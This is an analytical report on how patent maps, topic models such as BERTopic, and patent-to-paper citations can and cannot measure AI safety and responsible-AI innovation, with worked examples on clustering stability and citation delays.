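Text and citations probably agree more often than they do in this example. *PaECTER* (2024) trained a model to embed patent texts, using the citations that examiners add. When related patents were mixed with 25 irrelevant ones, the model ranked the first related patent at 1.32 on average, where 1 is a perfect score. But telling related patents from irrelevant ones is fairly easy, so the test is weaker evidence about patents like C, which have real connections to two fields.

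### How AI patents spread across the map

In January 2026 CSET used the clusters to study where AI appears among the world's patents. It took its labels for AI patents from a project with the analysis firm 1790 Analytics. Thomas and Murdick (2020) describe in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* how that project found AI patents by combining keywords and classification codes. Their database held 155,770 AI patent families for January 2000 to March 2020.

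Thomas and Murdick sorted each patent family by how the invention works, what it does and where people can use it. A family can have several labels. A self-driving car with speech recognition could count as machine learning, speech processing and transportation. None of the three criteria covers whether an invention makes AI safer. There is a "Security" label, but their example is AI that encrypts communications, which protects the communications rather than making AI safer.

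CSET found at least one AI patent in 30,841 clusters, or 26.5 per cent of the total. It then grouped the clusters by the share of their patents that involve AI:

| Share of AI patents | Example of a cluster | Patents in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | Editing the genes of soybeans and other crops | 490 |
| 5–10% | Compressing and searching genome sequences | 1,138 |
| 10–25% | Detecting falls and preventing injuries | 3,424 |
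| 25–50% | Predicting leaks in well and gas drilling | 422 |
| 50–75% | Finding nodules in images of human lungs | 2,717 |
| 75–100% | Computing hardware modelled on the brain | 3,528 |

Clusters with a higher share of AI patents are more likely to belong to computing. CSET says that medical equipment, chemicals and telecommunications also appear to have adopted AI more than other categories. It suggests that clusters with few AI patents often represent early uses of AI, and those with many represent mature uses. Its other explanation is that AI may be one of several ways to do a job in a cluster with few AI patents, while a cluster with many may be about AI itself.

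The second explanation fits the examples at least as well. Plant breeders might always use AI in about 3 per cent of their inventions because most gene editing does not need it. To show that a low share marks an early stage, CSET would have to follow the same clusters over time and see their shares rise, but its map covers only a single moment.

The figure of 26.5 per cent also needs care, because one mislabelled patent is enough for a cluster to be counted as containing AI. If the method wrongly labelled one patent family in 2,000 as AI, and these errors fell at random, about 26 per cent of clusters with 600 families would contain a false AI patent even if no real AI patents existed. Actual errors probably concentrate in subjects close to AI, which would reduce the number of clusters affected. Still, the share of AI patents within each cluster is better evidence of AI's spread than the number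 of clusters that contain any.

Searching for the word "safety" would be misleading for patents, as it is for papers, because the clusters on falls and drilling leaks both contain many inventions that use AI to protect people from accidents.

### What the map covers

The Map of Patents draws on 107 patent authorities, including those of the United States, China, Japan and Europe. ETO notes that it does not cover classified patents. It measures a cluster's size by counting only patent families first filed in the past ten years. Many records lack the type of organisation that owns the patent, so the split between companies and universities is less reliable than the list of leading owners.

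The map includes applications that have not been granted, some of which never will be, so it shows what companies are working on earlier than a map of granted patents would. Of the 287,532 documents in Thomas and Murdick's database of AI patents, 80 per cent were applications. They report that in 2017 China granted 26 per cent of applications from domestic applicants and 68 per cent of those from foreigners, although the overall rate in 2019 was 45 per cent. A count of applications could therefore rank countries quite differently from a count of grants.

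ETO ranks clusters in two ways. The first uses the share of a cluster's patent families with at least one granted patent, excluding the latest three years because many of those applications are still pending. The second uses the share of families filed in more than one jurisdiction.

The growth rating compares each cluster's growth over the past three years with that of all the others, dating each patent family by its first grant. If companies filed many applications for chatbot safeguards in 2024, most of the American ones would receive decisions in 2026 or later, so the rating would barely reflect them before then.

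### Looking for safety inventions

The map has no filter for AI safety. ETO derived its AI subfields from the Association for Computing Machinery's classification, which divides AI mainly by methods and tasks such as planning and computer vision. A user might try to combine the AI filter with the map's cybersecurity filters. But by default, a cluster passes each filter if at least 10 per cent of its patents belong to that field, so the AI patents and the cybersecurity patents in a cluster can be entirely different. Many patents that belong to both fields will use AI to detect computer intrusions.

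An analyst could instead start with seed patents, a small set that experts agree are about AI safety, and see which clusters contain them. For example, the security company HiddenLayer lists 14 of its own patents under the protection of language models, five under the integrity of models and two under monitoring systems in use. The company chose these categories itself, so an expert would have to read the patents first. Users can't search the public map for individual patents, so the analyst would need the downloadable dataset. ETO says the dataset includes the patents in each cluster, but the fields it lists cover only the top ones.

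If 15 of 20 seed patents were in the same two clusters, the analyst would have a good place to start reading, but if they were spread across 20 clusters, the map would have no distinct safety group. The result depends on which seeds the analyst chooses. Seeds from one security company would lead to clusters on attacks and data leaks and would probably miss interpretability and human-feedback training.

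Searching for terms such as "adversarial robustness", "explainability" and "watermarking" is another way to find relevant clusters. The dataset gives each cluster a title, a summary and five key concepts. Gemini, Google's language model, generates the titles and summaries from the cluster's main categories, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central patents. These describe a cluster's typical content well enough, but a cluster of 600 patent families with 30 on adversarial robustness would probably have a title about image recognition.

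The terms vary in precision. "Explainability" is fairly specific to AI, but "watermarking" also covers banknotes and copyright marks in films. Even within AI, it can mean marking a model to prove who owns it or marking its output to show that it is artificial. Patent applicants also have reasons to avoid standard terms. CSET notes that they choose their language strategically, to protect an invention from competitors and to defend their claims in court.

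The most thorough approach would follow CSET's study of AI by labeling every patent as safety or not, then calculating the share of safety patents in each cluster. This would reveal small groups of safety patents in clusters about other topics, and these groups may well account for most safety patents.

### Safety features inside products

Suppose a medical company invents software that finds nodules in lung scans and warns the doctor when a scan looks unlike those the model was trained on. The warning is a monitoring method and counts as AI safety technology. But the abstract is mainly about nodules, the codes cover medical imaging, and the examiner cites other patents on lung scans, so all three signals point to the cluster on lung images. If the warning appears only in a later claim or in the description, the text comparison doesn't include it.

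Vehicle patents raise the same difficulty as patent C. In a patent on a car, the checks on its vision system may be one feature among many. The patents most likely to form a safety cluster cover general methods that apply to any model, such as a new way to train classifiers against altered images. An analyst who counts only safety clusters will therefore miss much of the safety work inside products.

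To see how large the gap could be, suppose there are 3,000 safety families. A few specialised clusters, which hold 2,000 families in total, contain 1,200 of them, and the other 1,800 are spread over 300 application clusters with six in each.

| Method | Families counted | True safety families among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every family in the specialised clusters | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 40% |
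| Also classify each family in the application clusters | 7,184 | 2,820 | 39% | 94% |

The second row assumes 600 families in each application cluster and a classifier that finds 90 per cent of safety patents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The classifier would find 1,620 safety families but also flag 3,564 others, because safety patents make up only 1 per cent of the 180,000 families in the application clusters. Someone would have to read the flagged patents, or a large sample of them, to get a reliable count of safety patents.

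The application clusters may be more useful than the specialised ones to a regulator who wants to know whether safety work reaches products. A warning system in a lung-imaging patent indicates that a medical company considered the problem and thought its solution worth protecting. A general method in a specialised cluster provides less evidence about how it is used.

### Published counts

WIPO notes that patent analysts generally have to develop their own groupings because classification codes are limited. Few analysts have published groupings for AI safety. The available figures cover parts of the subject or related subjects, and none comes with enough detail for an outsider to check it.

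The largest count comes from PatSnap, a company that sells patent data. Its *Explainable AI Patent Landscape 2026* counts 5,644 patent families on explainable AI but does not give the search query or any estimate of precision or recall. The patents retrieved suggest the query was loose. The most cited patent is about "digital twins" for analysing vibration, and another of the top four is about managing fleets of robots. PatSnap warns readers not to treat the most cited patents as the most specific to the topic.

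PatSnap also places an oddly large number of families in the latest years, with 1,861 in 2025 and 898 in 2026, together almost half of the total, compared with 722 in 2024. If these were filing years, most of these families should still be unpublished because of the 18-month delay. Either the chart uses publication dates, or many applicants asked for early publication, which Indian law allows. India is the leading jurisdiction, and the two largest applicants are Indian universities. One of them, SR University, has 151 families, but only one falls in a three-year window that PatSnap adjusted for publication delay, so nearly all of its filings must be very recent. A filing drive at a few universities may explain much of the apparent boom.

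PatSnap's results include 1,136 patent records with a code for health informatics and 576 with a code for diagnosis and surgery. If the query is even roughly right, a good deal of work on explainability is in medical patents, which a search of computing clusters would miss.

*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute for the claim that, as of April 2022, privacy protection accounted for 63 per cent of "global AI technology patents", interpretability for 10 per cent and fairness for 6 per cent. Nearly two thirds of all AI patents are unlikely to concern privacy, so the shares more plausibly refer only to patents on trustworthy AI, a much smaller group. The figures may come from the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, which CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated institute, published in April 2022 and which covers trustworthiness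 and safety. The percentages cannot be converted into patent counts without the total they are based on and the search method.

At the other extreme, *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) includes 28 patents. Its appendix contains ChatGPT's summary of their abstracts, with themes ranging from transparency to general improvements in model performance. The review covers responsible AI, which is broader than safety, and its set of patents is too small to measure how many exist in the area, though it can illustrate what they look like.

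We found no reliable overall count of AI safety patents, although one may exist in another language or in a commercial database. A regulator who needs this number now would have to commission a count.

Methods for such a study exist. *Identifying technology clusters based on automated patent landscaping* (2023) describes how people can correct an automated patent search with a manageable amount of reading, and reports tests on six technologies, including computer vision and self-driving vehicles. For American patents, the USPTO already maintains a dataset that labels AI inventions. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) extended it to documents published through 2023 in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, and retrained the classifier with extra examples close to the boundary between AI and other subjects.

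Borderline examples would matter even more for safety, where human-feedback training and methods for handling noisy data serve two purposes. According to beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset*, the USPTO's original dataset divided AI into eight components, including machine learning, computer vision and AI hardware, but not safety. To add a safety component, the office would need a written definition, a few thousand expert-labelled patents, and a fresh sample of both computing and application patents to test the result.

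## Whether the groupings survive a change of method

CSET's map is one way of grouping the world's patents. Another method would produce different groups, and a second run of the same method might too. If an analyst reports that patents on monitoring AI systems are growing faster than patents on robustness, a regulator needs to know whether this is true of the inventions themselves or only results from how the software grouped them.

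Two recent studies show how this problem arises. Both used BERTopic, a popular topic model (a program that groups texts by content and describes each group by its typical words). Emer, Mina and Vandin (2025), in *The anatomy of Green AI technologies*, used it to sort 63,326 "Green AI" patents into 16 technological domains. These are American AI patents that also have a climate technology classification code. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used it for a first look at 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers, which they then categorised by hand. Green AI is a different subject from AI safety, but an analyst could group safety patents in the same way.

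### How BERTopic forms groups

BERTopic first computes an embedding for each text. Emer and colleagues used a small, fast model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which represents each patent abstract as 384 numbers.

A program called UMAP then reduces the 384 numbers to a few, often two, so that each patent becomes a point on a flat map. UMAP finds each patent's nearest neighbours among the original embeddings and moves the points until those neighbours lie close together on the map. A flat map can't preserve every distance, so some patents end up beside others they barely resemble. UMAP also uses random numbers, so a second run produces a slightly different map.

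Next, a program called HDBSCAN finds crowded regions on the map. If every two points closer than a chosen distance were linked, a very short distance would leave almost every patent alone, and a very long one would join them all into a single group. HDBSCAN keeps the groups of at least a minimum size that persist over the widest range of distances. Patents in sparse regions stay ungrouped, and analysts call them outliers.

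Finally, BERTopic scores the words in each group to find the most typical ones. Emer and colleagues give this formula:

score = word's share of all words in the group × log(number of groups ÷ number of groups containing the word)

Suppose "irrigation" makes up 2 per cent of the words in one group and appears in none of the other 15. Its score is 0.02 × log(16), or 0.055. "System" might make up 5 per cent of the words, but if it appears in all 16 groups, its score is zero because log(16 ÷ 16) is zero. A person usually names the group after reading its highest-scoring words.

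### What the two studies chose

Emer and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings. They varied the number of neighbours UMAP considers, how tightly it packs the points, the number of dimensions and the minimum group size. They rejected any result with 20 per cent or more outliers, or with fewer than 5 or more than 30 groups. Among the rest, they looked for high coherence (the top words of a group tend to occur in the same abstracts) and high diversity (different groups have different top words).

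The winning combination gave 16 groups and left 7,656 patents, or 12.1 per cent, ungrouped. Its diversity was 81.25 per cent, or 130 different words among the 160 top words. The number 16 therefore depends partly on the limits the researchers set, and citing it as the number of technologies that make up Green AI would be a mistake. Coherence and diversity measure only the quality of the word lists, so two runs could both score well and still put many patents in different groups.

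The groups vary widely in size. "Data Processing & Memory Management" has 27,435 patents, about half of all grouped patents, while the smallest group, on turbine blade cooling, has 352. The published sizes add up to 54,681, which is 989 fewer than the number of patents left after excluding outliers. The article does not explain the gap.

Emer and colleagues simplified the map by circling neighbouring domains by eye to form four "macro-domains". They grouped solar cells with irrigation, lighting and medicine, but put power grids and batteries in a separate macro-domain for smart energy.

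Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences. Their safety papers were the 383 from their earlier review and 1,397 more from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. They published the BERTopic results as coloured plots in an appendix and said they used them only to help draw up categories. They refined the categories together over three rounds, arriving at 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories.

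| Choice | Green AI patents | Ethics and safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Abstracts | Titles and abstracts |
| Embedding model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | SentenceBERT, version not stated |
| Dimensions after reduction | 2 | 2 in the published plots |
| Minimum group size | 200 | Not stated |
| Number of groups | 16 | Not stated |
| Random seed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outliers | 12.1%, left ungrouped | Not stated |
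| Final categories | 16 named domains, then 4 macro-domains drawn by eye | Assigned by hand by one reader |

The gaps in the last column barely weaken that study's main findings, because they are based on the hand-made labels. The plots alone would be poor evidence that safety research falls into particular topics.

Neither study offers strong validation. Emer and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs give slightly different groups. They say they checked for consistency and found high stability, but give no figures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh showed the papers to their reader in random order to reduce bias, but they had only one reader, so they could not measure how often a second would have agreed. In ETO's project, readers disagreed on a quarter of the articles when they only had to decide whether each one concerned safety, which is easier than choosing among 56 risks.

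### How to measure agreement

An analyst can compare two groupings pair by pair. Suppose one run sorts six patents into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and a second run sorts them into {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}. Six patents form 15 pairs:

| | Number of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Together in both runs | 2 | ab, ef |
| Together only in the first run | 4 | ac, bc, de, df |
| Together only in the second run | 1 | cd |
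| Apart in both runs | 8 | all others |

The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.67. This sounds better than it is, because even random groupings would agree that many pairs belong apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by counting the pairs that are together and subtracting the number expected by chance:

index = (together in both − expected) ÷ (average number together per run − expected)

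The first run puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 3 together, an average of 4.5. If the second run had filled its groups at random, 6 × 3 ÷ 15 = 1.2 pairs would be together in both runs on average. The index is therefore (2 − 1.2) ÷ (4.5 − 1.2), or 0.24. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0, so these two groupings have little in common.

Egger (2026) reports in *TriTopic* that, for real topic models, standard software often reaches an index of only about 0.72 between runs. This figure is a rough indication at best, because Egger developed a competing tool and gives the figure in the introduction without naming the texts it is based on.

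An index of 0.72 is also consistent with either small or large changes in the growth rates. With 16 groups of equal size, the second run could have moved about one patent in seven to another group at random, which would alter most growth rates only slightly. It could also have split 13 or 14 of the groups in half, which could alter nearly all the growth rates.

Large groups dominate the index, because the number of pairs rises with the square of a group's size. In the Green AI data, the data processing domain accounts for about 91 per cent of all pairs that share a group. If a second run merged the 542 weather radar patents into the power grid domain and changed nothing else, the index would still be about 0.995. But the weather radar domain, which Emer and colleagues suggest governments might support, would no longer exist. An analyst should therefore report how stable each group is as well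 as the overall index.

### The effect of the random seed

*ibUMAP* (2026) ran several versions of UMAP five times each on dozens of datasets, with and without a fixed seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. It reports that the standard UMAP software gave identical results every time with a fixed seed. Without one, no dataset gave identical results in all five runs. A version for graphics cards produced a different first run on one of 71 datasets even with a fixed seed.

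Publishing the seed lets others reproduce a result, but the result could still be specific to that seed. Checking this requires runs with other seeds.

Egger ran BERTopic with three seeds on four collections of text, including one of 2,000 scientific abstracts, and scored how well the groups matched known subject categories on a scale from 0 to 1. BERTopic scored 0.51 on average, with a typical variation of 0.026 between seeds. This variation is small, but two runs can match the known categories equally well and still differ from each other. On the scientific abstracts, BERTopic and two older, quite different methods all scored between 0.505 and 0.508, but these similar scores do not show that the methods formed the same groups.

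The random seed may matter most when there are few groups. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) tested LDA, an older topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics. Of the topic counts it tried, the seed made the most difference with 5 topics and the least with 200. If this also holds for BERTopic, the small sets of broad categories that policymakers generally prefer would depend more on the seed than larger sets of narrow ones.

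The four macro-domains in the Green AI study depend on the broad layout of the map. *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) found that UMAP kept the broad layout more stable between seeds than the other methods it tested. The macro-domains may therefore stay largely intact with a different seed, but they may change if a different person draws the circles.

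### The effect of the settings

*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) reports the largest test of BERTopic's settings, with 1,140 runs on two collections of sentences. In the larger collection, the number of ungrouped sentences ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. The twentieth-largest group had 117 sentences in one run and 1,421 in another. These ranges reflect both chance and differences in settings. Patent groupings may vary less, because single sentences are probably harder to group than patent abstracts.

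Compton's results also suggest that analysts can't borrow good settings from another study. The correlation between the number of ungrouped sentences and a measure of how evenly the groups were filled was −0.55 in the smaller collection and +0.57 in the larger one.

**Minimum size.** Emer and colleagues tried several minimum group sizes, including 500 patents. At that minimum, their domains on fuel cells (377 patents) and turbine cooling (352) could not have existed as separate groups. They chose a minimum of 200, which is four times CSET's. At 200, a new safety technology with 150 patents would end up in a larger group or among the outliers.

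The winning Green AI settings reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. *LR-Robot* (2026), a framework for reviewing financial research, also chose its BERTopic settings by coherence and diversity, but it considered only 5, 8 or 10 dimensions, so it could not have selected the Green AI settings. Each search finds only the best of the options the researchers included.

Emer and colleagues left outliers ungrouped to keep the domains pure, although BERTopic can assign them to the nearest group afterwards. The 7,656 outliers outnumber every domain except data processing. If 7 per cent of them belonged to weather radar, that domain would double in size. In Egger's tests, BERTopic left 15 per cent of the scientific abstracts ungrouped and 28 per cent of the texts in one news collection. In safety technology, the patents of most interest may be more likely to be left out, because a new kind of method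 has few similar patents to be grouped with.

There is less published evidence on whether the groupings depend on the embedding model. Emer and colleagues chose theirs mainly for speed. They say it is about five times faster than a common alternative of similar quality, but they report no results for a second model. Repeating the analysis with PaECTER, the model trained on examiners' citations, would be a natural check. Embeddings can also reflect writing style. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on ethics and safety have become more similar over time, but they caution that generative AI tools may be making all scientific writing more uniform.

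Emer and colleagues used only abstracts, so their groups, like CSET's, don't reflect the patents' claims. CSET also uses classification codes and citations. *A Text-Embedding-based Approach to Measure Patent-to-Patent Technological Similarity* (Hain, Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2020) reviews the weaknesses of both. Classification codes are often too broad to capture what an invention does, and very similar patents can have codes in distant parts of the system. Citations miss many related patents because applicants sometimes withhold citations and both inventors and examiners tend to cite work done near them.

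Even specialists in topic models rarely test all this. *S³* (2024), which introduced another topic model, says BERTopic is widely known to be sensitive to its settings. But it compared the models without adjusting their settings and with a single seed, because more runs would have taken too long. It did try several embedding models.

### Labels and hand-made categories

Renaming a group of patents can change what readers conclude about it, even though the patents in it stay the same. One Green AI domain has the typical words "microbiome", "clinical", "physiological", "therapeutic" and "disease". Emer and colleagues named it "Clinical Microbiome & Therapeutics" and found that it has the most citations and the highest market value of the 16 domains. Every word except "microbiome" would fit medical technology in general. A regulator could conclude from this finding that research on gut bacteria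 is unusually valuable for the climate, when much of the group might concern other medical inventions.

The typical words need checking. "Systems" is one of the five words listed for each of four domains, but it must occur in every group, so the formula should give it a score of about zero. The lists probably come from a variant of the formula. Also, the official code for cleaner manufacturing appears 14,563 times in the dataset, but no domain has a name related to manufacturing. Those patents must be in domains with other names, perhaps including "Irrigation & Agricultural Water Management", whose typical words include "systems", "flow" and "process".

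Sorting by hand avoids random seeds, but someone still has to decide how fine the categories should be. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, the most common safety risk is "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 papers. Three other categories all concern data that differ from what a model learned from: data distribution shifts (119 papers), drift in training and input data (100) and out-of-distribution inputs (140). A single category for them would have between 140 and 359 papers, depending on how many papers received more than one of the labels. At the upper end, it would replace modeling choices as the most common risk.

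### How a split changes a trend

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether work on robustness is speeding up. One run of a topic model puts all robustness patents in a single group. Another run on the same patents separates defences against attacks on language models from methods for handling noisy sensor data.

| Group | First period | Second period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robustness patents | 400 | 600 | 50% |
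| Defences for language models | 100 | 250 | 150% |
| Handling noisy sensor data | 300 | 350 | 17% |

All three growth rates are correct. The regulator would see steady growth with the first grouping and might do nothing. With the second, it would see one technology growing quickly and another barely growing, and might direct research money to the slower one. If the two runs differ only in their random seed, the spending decision depends on that seed.

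In the Green AI study, patents on lighting have declined, but the map puts them in the same macro-domain as data processing, which has more than 20 times as many patents and is growing strongly. A chart of the four macro-domains would therefore hide the decline. The data processing domain holds half of the grouped patents, so it could also hide shrinking technologies.

An analyst who is free to choose among groupings can, without being dishonest, settle on the one that produces the most interesting result. A group that grows by 150 per cent attracts more attention than one that grows by 50 per cent, so published studies may overstate how fast particular technologies are growing.

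### Can several groupings be right?

Defenders of these methods can reply that no single correct grouping exists. A health ministry would want the warning system for lung scans grouped with other medical software, while an AI regulator would want it grouped with other monitoring methods. Hain and colleagues cite research showing that official classifications differ in a similar way, with some giving more weight to how an invention works and others to the industry that uses it. That research recommends that analysts consult several classifications.

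This defence is sound for choices that reflect a purpose. An analyst studying research budgets may reasonably want a few broad groups, while one looking for new defences against attacks needs many small ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's hand-made categories let a paper belong to three groups at once, which suits inventions with several uses better than BERTopic's single group per text.

The defence doesn't apply to random seeds, because two runs that differ only in their seed serve the same purpose, so any difference between them is noise. The defence is also weak for settings that the analyst had no real reason to choose. For example, few people could explain why a study of a climate technology should use 30 neighbours rather than 50.

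A stable grouping isn't necessarily useful, because a method can make the same mistakes every time. In Egger's tests, an older method called NMF varied least between seeds, typically by 0.005 compared with 0.026 for BERTopic. But it matched the known categories less well, scoring 0.42 on average compared with 0.51. A study therefore needs to show that its groups are stable and, separately, that they make sense to people who know the field.

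### What a study should report

Many studies omit even the basic settings. Compton searched the literature on topic models and found that 80 per cent of the publications mentioned UMAP, but only 9 per cent mentioned the minimum cluster size and 9 per cent the number of neighbours. Nobody can repeat the analysis without these settings. A study should state them, along with the text used, the embedding model, the seed, the share of outliers and how the researchers named or merged the groups.

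A study should then repeat its analysis with other seeds. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), for example, used a topic model to examine what "openness" means and compared each topic with those from five other seeds to find any that failed to reappear. A topic could match several others, so one that split in two did not count as missing. The researchers also reviewed the topics by hand.

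The groupings should also be tested under different settings. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) measures how much a model's topics change from one setting to another, because analysts have no reliable defaults and have to explore. For every pair of runs, it matches the topics so that the total difference is as small as possible, then uses the remaining difference as a measure of the model's instability. An analyst could use the same matching to follow one group of safety patents through many runs.

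Computing time is not much of an obstacle to repeating the analysis. Each model's embeddings need to be calculated only once, and BERTopic took 11 seconds per run on average in Egger's tests, which used up to 2,000 texts. Larger collections take longer, but Emer and colleagues completed 54 runs on more than 63,000 patents. They could have reported how far the acceptable runs agreed with one another, and others still can, because Emer and colleagues have published their data and code.

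The most expensive step would be having specialists read perhaps 300 patents and sort them by technology without seeing the computer's groups. At least two specialists should label each patent, because their rate of agreement limits how closely we can expect software to match their labels. If two experts disagree on a fifth of the patents, a topic model that disagrees with either of them on a fifth is doing as well as a person.

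An analyst can test a finding by checking whether it holds across repeated runs of the grouping. Suppose the experts identify 40 patents on defences for language models. In each of 60 runs, with 20 seeds at each of three settings, the analyst finds the groups that contain most of the 40 and calculates those groups' growth. If growth exceeds 100 per cent in 57 of the 60 runs, a regulator can rely on the finding that this technology is growing fast. If growth ranges from 20 to 150 per cent across the runs, the analyst should report only the growth of robustness patents as a whole.

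Some of the Green AI findings don't depend on the groups, so changing the grouping method wouldn't affect them. These include the record number of patents in 2023 and the fall in the share held by the ten largest owners, from 34.2 per cent in 1985–1990 to 22.6 per cent in 2015–2020. The decline in combustion engine patents would probably also survive a change of method, since words such as "ignition" and "exhaust" clearly distinguish them from other patents.

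The finding that weather radar patents receive many citations but have little market value is less secure. The domain has 542 patents, and market values are available for only 42 per cent of the whole dataset. At that rate, the average would be based on about 230 patents, and a different seed or minimum group size could change which patents are included.

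## Following responsible-AI research into patents

Grouping papers and patents by subject shows which topics people are working on, but not whether a company used a particular piece of research. Patents' references to scientific papers, called patent-to-paper citations, are more direct evidence. Analysts often use them to measure how much research is used in inventions.

Two research teams have traced responsible-AI research into patents. Responsible AI is a broader category than AI safety technology, since it also covers fairness, privacy, accountability and social effects. Both teams found that American patents cite few papers on the subject. This could be because companies make little use of the research, but several other explanations also fit the numbers.

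### From keywords to patents and code

For *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia collected papers from leading venues in six areas of computing, such as computer vision and human-computer interaction. They added every paper from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, and 57,754 papers with publicly available code. Removing surveys and papers published before 2015 or after 2022 left 174,705 papers.

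To find papers on responsible AI, the researchers started with 31 keywords from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They dropped "robustness", "accuracy", "validation" and others because these words appear in AI papers on almost any subject. They then added terms on sustainability, governance and accountability, ending with 25 keywords. They used a language model to compute embeddings for the keywords and the abstracts, matched each paper to its closest keyword, and kept the 1,747 papers with similarity scores above the 99th percentile.

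The threshold selects the top 1 per cent of the 174,705 papers, which gives 1,747. It would have selected about as many from a collection of the same size with no research on responsible AI. The 95th percentile, which the researchers mention as an alternative, would have selected about 8,700. The 1,747 papers are a sample of research close to the keywords, and their number doesn't measure the size of the field.

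The researchers next extracted titles and authors from the references in American patents and matched them with the papers. To find the papers' code, they used Papers With Code, a website that links papers to GitHub repositories (online folders of software).

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a US patent | Linked to a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
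| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

Septiandri and colleagues conclude that the responsible-AI papers cited in patents focus on sustainability and privacy. The sustainability finding rests on nine papers. If patents had cited only six of them, the sustainability share would have been 5.2 per cent, below that of explainability.

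The 97 papers with patent citations account for 5.6 per cent of the sample but 37 per cent of its academic citations. This pattern doesn't establish that inventors used these papers. Inventors may well draw on the best research, but a patent attorney who needs a reference on privacy is also more likely to come across a famous paper than an obscure one.

The share with repositories needs more caution because up to a third of the papers entered the collection for having public code, which raises the share. The typical paper with code has only one repository, and the researchers note that authors often create repositories themselves to demonstrate impact. A link to a repository therefore shows that somebody, often the method's inventor, released code for it, but not that a company put the code into a product.

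The researchers report that 16.9 per cent of computer vision papers and 18.7 per cent of language processing papers reached patents or repositories, and they describe the rates for responsible AI as lower. This is hard to reconcile with their own counts. If the 63 papers that reached both are counted once, 894 of the 1,747 responsible-AI papers, or 51 per cent, reached at least one. The comparison therefore isn't reliable evidence for a regulator that responsible-AI research spreads more slowly than other AI research.

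### How long the research takes to arrive

Many of the papers were too recent to have patent citations by 2022, so a simple average of the observed delays would be too short. The researchers used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which allows for events that have not happened yet. For each year after publication, it takes the papers that are old enough to observe and had no patent citation at the start of that year, and calculates the share that still had none at the end. Multiplying these shares up to a given year gives the probability that a paper still has no patent citation by then.

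Suppose patents cite 10 of 1,000 papers in the first year, so 99 per cent remain uncited. In the eighth year, only 20 papers are old enough to count, and patents cite 5 of them, so 75 per cent of that group remain uncited. These five papers lower the curve far more than the first ten. The right-hand end of such a curve can therefore depend on very few papers.

Septiandri and colleagues report a delay of about one year for repositories. For patents, they report up to eight years in the abstract but an average of more than eight in the results section. The papers they studied date from 2015 or later and the patents from 2022 or earlier, so the data cannot include a delay longer than eight years. The eight-year figure is probably the point where their curves approach a 50% chance of a citation, a level they mark on the chart. It suggests that patent citations arrive slowly, but it is too uncertain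 to predict the delay for any particular paper.

They suggest that patent procedure explains part of the delay and that researchers may also be producing papers on popular topics faster than companies can turn them into patents. The difference between patents and repositories is weak evidence of which route companies prefer, because an author can post code on the day a paper appears, while somebody has to make a new invention before a patent can cite the paper.

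### Which institutions wrote the papers

The researchers ranked institutions by how many of their papers reached patents or repositories. The National University of Singapore led with 17, followed by Google with 15, Cornell with 14 and Carnegie Mellon with 13. Ten of the top 20 are American, five European and five Asian. They take this as a sign that influence is spread more widely around the world than people had recognised.

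Repositories account for most of this result. Of Singapore's 17 papers, 16 are in repositories and one is in a patent. In the patent column for the top 20, American institutions have a total of 20 papers, European ones nine and Asian ones five. These totals count a paper more than once if its authors work at several of the institutions. Cornell leads the patent column with only five papers, so one or two new citations could change the ranking. The analysis also covers only American patents, so it may miss Asian and European research that local companies patented at home.

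### Counting the companies that publish

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026), Ahmed, Das and colleagues started with 1,771 firms that had at least one American AI patent and collected the firms' 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022. Of these firms, 519 had published on AI, and 34.5 per cent of those (about 179) had published at least one paper on responsible AI.

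This percentage depends heavily on how much each firm publishes. Suppose every AI paper had a 2 per cent chance of concerning responsible AI. A firm with 10 AI papers would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one such paper, and a firm with 100 would have an 87 per cent chance. Many of the firms with none may have none because they publish little about AI.

Comparing ratios avoids this problem. The researchers calculated the ratio of responsible-AI papers to conventional-AI papers (all other AI research) for the 100 firms with the most AI papers and for 100 leading American universities. On average, the firms had a lower ratio, and weighting papers by citations did not remove the gap. IBM, Google and Microsoft published at rates comparable to those of elite universities. The 100 firms also include Schlumberger, Volvo, Pfizer and Exxon Mobil, so the average covers more than the companies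 that build widely used AI systems.

The researchers labelled the papers by combining two classifiers. One uses the abstract and supplies 70 per cent of the score, and the other uses the title and the name of the journal or conference and supplies the remaining 30 per cent. A paper counts as responsible AI if its combined score is above 50 per cent.

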